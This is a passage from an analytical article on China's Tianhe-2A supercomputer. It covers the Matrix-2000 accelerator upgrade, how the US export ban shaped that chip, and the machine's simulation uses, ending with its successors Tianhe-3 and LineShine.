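| Memory (PB) | 1.4 | about 3 | 3.4 |
| Network port, each way (Gb/s) | 80 | 112 | 112 |
| Power (MW) | 17.8 | about 18 | 18.5 |

TOP500 does not explain why the peak rose from 94.97 petaflops to 100.68. The number of cores did not change, so the likely reason is a faster clock. An accelerator clock speed of about 1.28 GHz would account for the difference.

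The new network, TH Express-2+, also cut the delay between nodes from 1.57 microseconds to 1 microsecond. Its ports carry 40% more data than the old ones, but a node's peak speed rose by at least 56%, so the imbalance between arithmetic and communication got slightly worse.

Tianhe-2A reached 61% of its peak on Linpack, which The Next Platform (2018) noted was almost exactly the same share as with the Phis. Feldman had expected 70 to 80 petaflops at best. The result put the machine fourth, two places lower than before the upgrade, behind TaihuLight and two new American machines, Summit and Sierra. The same speed would have put it first on any list up to November 2015.

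Power consumption rose by less than 4%, a real achievement given that Linpack speed rose by 81%. NUDT's own comparison overstates the gain in efficiency, however. Wang's slides show an improvement from 1.9 to 5.4 gigaflops per watt, but the first figure uses Linpack speed and the second uses peak speed. On Linpack, efficiency rose from 1.9 to 3.3 gigaflops per watt, compared with 6.05 for TaihuLight and nearly 14 for Summit.

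Tianhe-2A was not among the top five on HPCG in June 2018, according to TOP500's announcement of that list (2018). The original Tianhe-2 had led the HPCG ranking in 2014 with 0.580 petaflops, slightly below the K computer's third-place score of 0.603 in 2018. NUDT may not have submitted a new result. If it did and the result was poor, the chip's slow memory would be the obvious explanation.

### Did the ban cause the chip?

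According to Wang, NUDT switched from Knights Landing to its own accelerator in early 2015 "due to some reasons". It hoped to have the new chips in place by 2016. In September 2017, the upgrade was about a quarter complete, with the rest due by November. The November TOP500 list still showed the old machine. Tianhe-2A did not enter the list until June 2018, almost three years after Lu's presentation.

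WikiChip concludes that NUDT was already planning the Matrix-2000 before the ban and that the ban accelerated it. Lu gave the chip's speed, power, memory and internal layout in July 2015, five months after the ban, and nobody designs a processor of this size in five months. Even counting from the Commerce Department's first notice to Intel in August 2014, NUDT would have had less than a year. Lu also said at the conference that NUDT had been working on signal processors for several years. Dongarra wrote in his 2017 report that after the embargo NUDT took "about two years to design and implement a replacement", which cannot be right if he meant that NUDT started from nothing in February 2015.

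Without the ban, however, Tianhe-2 would have received Knights Landing, and the Matrix-2000 might have gone into a later machine or none at all. The ban may also have shaped the chip's design. If NUDT dropped the 2015 signal processor for a simpler chip, it did much of the work on the final version after the listing, and Dongarra's figure of two years would be about right for that work.

It is harder to show that the ban made NUDT work faster, which WikiChip and TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* both assume. Showing this would require NUDT's pre-2015 schedule for finishing the chip, which it has not published. The claim is plausible because NUDT urgently needed accelerators for a famous machine. TaihuLight, which TOP500's article presents as the most visible result of the faster effort, is weak evidence. It appeared only 16 months after the listing, so its processor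 must have been well advanced by the time of the listing.

### What NUDT did not replace

Tianhe-2A still depends on Intel's Xeons. They supply only about 8% of its peak speed, but they run the main programs and send work to the accelerators. NUDT had considered replacing the Xeons too. Lu's 2015 slides list the main processor as "Xeon or China CPU", and in September 2016 Dongarra still expected Chinese processors based on ARM's designs.

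The upgrade needed 3,584 more Xeons, which fill 14 new cabinets. Tianhe-2 had 32,000 and Tianhe-2A has 35,584, all of the same 2013 model. HPCwire, Wang and The Next Platform all report the larger machine but don't explain where the extra processors came from. NUDT may have bought them before the restrictions or kept them as spares. It could also have bought them through a middleman or under its alias, since they were fairly few and the model was old and common.

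It is also not fully known where and how the Matrix-2000 was made. "They claim it was fabbed in China," Dongarra told HPCwire, adding that NUDT did not want the manufacturing process disclosed. For TaihuLight's processor, Dongarra's slides list both a Chinese factory and the process, 28 nanometres. If a Chinese factory made the Matrix-2000, the United States could not easily cut off NUDT's supply, but if a foreign factory did, NUDT had replaced its dependence on Intel with dependence on a manufacturer that later US rules could reach.

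## What the machine was used for and where it stands in 2026

In 2013 NUDT said Tianhe-2 was for simulation, analysis and government security applications. Most of the work NUDT has shown in public is simulation. Yutong Lu's 2015 slides cover scramjet engines, large transport and passenger aircraft, and drug design, as well as services such as e-government, video processing and social network analysis. Lu also mentions a system for monitoring radio signals across 200 square kilometres of Guangzhou. A security agency could use some of these services, but Lu doesn't name one as a user. The slides don't include weapons work, but a public talk would be unlikely to, so they aren't evidence for or against the US nuclear allegation.

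### A scramjet on a third of the machine

A scramjet is a jet engine for hypersonic flight, at more than five times the speed of sound. Air passes through its combustion chamber faster than sound, so the fuel has only about a millisecond to mix and burn. Ground tests are short and expensive, which makes simulation valuable. Scramjets can power missiles as well as aircraft, so scramjet simulation has the clearest military value of the applications in Lu's slides.

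NUDT's simulation divided the engine into 26.88 billion cells. Turbulence is hard to simulate because the smallest eddies are much smaller than any practical cell. NUDT used a hybrid of two methods. The one that needs less computation, typically applied near the walls, calculates only the average flow and estimates the effect of all eddies with a formula. The more accurate one calculates the large eddies directly and estimates only the small ones.

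The run used 998,400 cores, or 5,120 full nodes. Lu calls it the largest scramjet combustion simulation up to that time and reports a parallel efficiency of 79%, meaning the cores achieved 79% of the speed they would have had if dividing the work among them had added no overhead.

The version for Xeons and Phis ran 8.63 to 13.86 times as fast as the original Xeon version. If both versions ran on the same number of nodes, the Phis can't explain all of this speedup, because a full node has only 8.1 times the peak speed of its two Xeons. Real programs such as NUDT's HCFD also gained much less from the Phis than this peak ratio would suggest. Much of the speedup probably came from rewriting a slow program, which would have made it faster on the Xeons too.

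### Forty million molecules against Ebola

NUDT also used Tianhe-2 to search for drugs against the Ebola virus. Its program, mD3DOCKxb, tries many positions in which a molecule might attach to a target protein and estimates how tightly it would bind in each. The program keeps the best positions, combines and alters them at random, and repeats the process. It also improves positions through small adjustments, which carry over to later rounds.

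Tianhe-2 processed 40 million molecules in 20 hours, about 560 a second. The calculation is easy to divide because each molecule is a separate problem. Handling the 800 terabytes of data was harder, and Lu names storage and network bandwidth as the bottlenecks. Spread evenly over 20 hours, the data would move at only 11 gigabytes a second, about a ninth of what the shared disks could take in, so the bottlenecks probably arose because thousands of nodes read and wrote at the same moments.

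The plan was to pick the best 100 molecules, test them in the laboratory and take the successful ones to clinical trials. Lu doesn't name any molecule that reached trials, so the medical value of the work is unclear.

### A target for quantum computers

In boson sampling, a quantum device sends photons through an optical network and records where they come out. Scott Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed it in 2011 as a task on which a fairly simple quantum device could beat any ordinary computer. An ordinary computer has to calculate a quantity called the permanent, which is like the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign in the formula changed to a plus. No fast method is known, and with the best algorithms the researchers tested, the work for n photons grows as n² × 2ⁿ, so each extra photon roughly doubles it.

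*A Benchmark Test of Boson Sampling on Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* measured how well a non-quantum computer could handle boson sampling. A 48 × 48 matrix took 75 minutes on 8,192 nodes. The largest runs used 13,000 nodes, with 312,000 Xeon cores, but the extra nodes did not always help much. A 46 × 46 matrix took 1,034 seconds on 13,000 nodes and 1,055 seconds on 8,192, apparently because a few slow nodes held up the rest.

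The researchers estimated that the full machine, including the Phis, would need about 100 minutes for each 50-photon sample. This is probably optimistic. The algorithm used in the largest runs produced large rounding errors on some matrices, so the researchers based the estimate on a second algorithm. They timed it on 256 nodes and extrapolated to 16,000, although their own large runs had shown that slow nodes can make such predictions inaccurate.

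### How much of the capacity did users get?

The 13,000-node runs left all the Phis idle, so they occupied 81% of the nodes but could use only about 10% of the machine's peak speed. Most of Tianhe-2's computing power was in the Phis, and writing programs that could use them took a long time.

Chi Xuebin, deputy director of the Computer Network Information Centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in the South China Morning Post in June 2014 that Tianhe-2 was at the world's frontier in calculating capacity but far behind American and Japanese machines in functionality. He said some users would need years or even a decade to write the necessary code. The scramjet and Ebola programs both ran on the Phis by 2015, so a decade was too pessimistic for them, but NUDT chose those examples to show off its machine. An outside group with an old program and no specialist help was in a much worse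 position.

When NUDT replaced the Phi with the Matrix-2000, users who had adapted their programs to the old chip had to change them again. OpenMP markings on heavy loops could stay, but users had to recompile the programs with NUDT's tools and divide each node's work between two accelerators instead of three. They also had to rewrite any code that used the Phi's vector instructions directly.

Some programs may even have become slower. Three Phis could together fetch perhaps 500 gigabytes a second from memory, judging by the measured speed of a slightly faster model, while the two Matrix-2000s that replaced them could fetch roughly 240. Flow simulations, such as the scramjet one, often depend on memory speed. They did have more memory to use, since the accelerators in each node now had 128 gigabytes instead of 24.

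### Tianhe-2A leaves the TOP500

Tianhe-2A ranked 31st in June 2025 (TOP500, 2025) but was missing from the June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). Faster machines had not pushed it off, because its 61.44 petaflops would have placed it 46th, ahead of 455 machines on the list, including the one in Abu Dhabi that holds that place.

The Guangzhou centre most likely shut Tianhe-2A down, although the list gives no reason for its absence. Its electricity use alone would have justified this. Tianhe-2A drew 18.5 megawatts, while Selene, a slightly faster Nvidia machine from 2020, draws 2.6 megawatts. El Dorado, a 2024 machine at Sandia National Laboratories, is faster still and draws 1.1 megawatts. But TaihuLight, which dates from 2016 and draws 15.4 megawatts, still ranked 27th, so this was not a general removal of old Chinese machines. Tianhe-2A does not seem to have returned to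 the list in November, when LineShine was the only big Chinese system reported, according to TOP500 (2026).

### Tianhe-3 and the MT-3000

NUDT's next large machine, Tianhe-3, has never been on the TOP500 list. China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the United States had put more Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*. Outsiders know about Tianhe-3 only from scientific papers and the trade press, whose accounts conflict.

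Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, reports that Tianhe-3 is at the Guangzhou centre and was apparently complete by December 2023. He puts its peak at about 2.05 exaflops and its Linpack performance at perhaps 1.57. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who ran a program on the machine for *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, give a peak of 1.6 exaflops and more than 110,000 nodes, each with an MT-3000 processor of up to 11.5 teraflops. But 110,000 of these processors would reach only 1.27 exaflops, so the machine must have considerably more nodes than that or a lower peak than either source reports. Even 1.27 exaflops would be more than twelve times the peak of Tianhe-2A.

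Morgan also reports that a prototype with "Matrix 2000+" accelerators reached 1.3 exaflops on Linpack in late 2021, with a peak of 1.7. This is hard to believe, because at the Matrix-2000's speed and power, the prototype would have needed almost 700,000 chips drawing more than 160 megawatts. Either the Matrix-2000+ was far better than the Matrix-2000, or the prototype used a different accelerator.

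The MT-3000 is better documented. It has 16 general-purpose cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores, so a single chip does the jobs of both the Xeon and the accelerator. Morgan instead describes an accelerator paired with a separate Phytium processor. In both accounts the main processor is Chinese, whereas Tianhe-2A still needed Intel's.

The MT-3000 continues the Matrix line and, like the Matrix-2000, is divided into four parts with their own memory, but its cores are much closer to the signal processor that Yutong Lu announced in 2015. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Yao Lu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes cores that use very long instruction words and each have a separate vector memory, which software has to fill and empty. Both features were in the 2015 design but not in the Matrix-2000 that NUDT delivered, which makes it more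 likely that NUDT had postponed the signal processor rather than abandoned it.

The MT-3000 achieves 45.4 gigaflops per watt at its peak, compared with about 10 for the Matrix-2000, but memory limits it even more than it limited the older chip. NUDT had planned high-bandwidth memory for the MT-3000 too, but the chip uses ordinary DDR4, which supplies only about 120 gigabytes a second. The Matrix-2000 probably had about the same bandwidth, with less than a quarter of the arithmetic speed. To run at full speed, the MT-3000 has to do about 96 operations for every byte it fetches, compared with about 20 for the Matrix-2000.

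Han and colleagues used Tianhe-3 to simulate how radiation and heat damage the steel of a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel. A neural network picks an atom's next jump, and the program treats the vessel as many small blocks and simulates each one separately. Increasing the number of nodes 32-fold, to 8,192, made the program run 29.4 times as fast, an efficiency of 92%. This efficiency was easier to reach because the blocks don't communicate with each other and the run used only about 7% of the machine.

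Yao Lu's team has also used the MT-3000 for AI, running Llama language models on it after writing the most important routines by hand in assembly language to get around the slow memory. With a seven-billion-parameter model, they report 62–73% more throughput than on two Nvidia V100S cards, in a comparison matched for peak performance. They also note that the Tianhe machines are still mostly used for traditional science and that AI programs tend to leave much of the hardware idle.

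### LineShine, a different line of chips

China returned to first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 with LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. It reached 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, 65 times Tianhe-2's 2013 result, and kept first place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

Morgan reports that the Shenzhen centre designed LineShine's LX2 processor with the Chinese technology company Huawei, and that its cores use the instruction set of the British company Arm. The LX2 does not descend from the Matrix-2000. Each LX2 has 304 cores running at 1.55 GHz. The core count on the June list implies 45,360 processors with a peak of 60.3 teraflops each, about 25 times that of a Matrix-2000.

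| | Matrix-2000 | MT-3000 | LX2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Tianhe-2A | Tianhe-3 | LineShine |
| Designer | NUDT | NUDT | Shenzhen centre and Huawei |
| Role | accelerator beside Intel Xeons | processor and accelerator in one | processor with built-in matrix units |
| Peak per chip (teraflops) | 2.46 | up to 11.5 | 60.3 |
| Main memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | high-bandwidth memory |

Yutong Lu links LineShine to Tianhe-2. In 2015 Lu, then a professor at NUDT, presented the plan for Tianhe-2A. Lu is now a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, the chief designer of LineShine and the director of the national centres in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Shenzhen Government Online (2026). LineShine's operating system is called Kylin, which is also the name of NUDT's system on Tianhe-2.

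LineShine avoids Tianhe-2's two main weaknesses. Instead of using separate accelerators, it has the units for bulk arithmetic inside the main processor, which reduces data copying between chips, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). Tianhe-2's programmers had spent much of their effort on that copying. The LX2 also has the high-bandwidth memory that Lu had promised for the Matrix-2000 eleven years earlier.

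LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, with 22 petaflops, but this is only 0.8% of its peak, a slightly lower share than Tianhe-2 reached in 2014. It draws 42.2 megawatts, 42% more than El Capitan, the American machine in second place, and is about 22% faster on Linpack. It came fourth on a version of Linpack that allows less precise arithmetic, closer to the kind AI uses.
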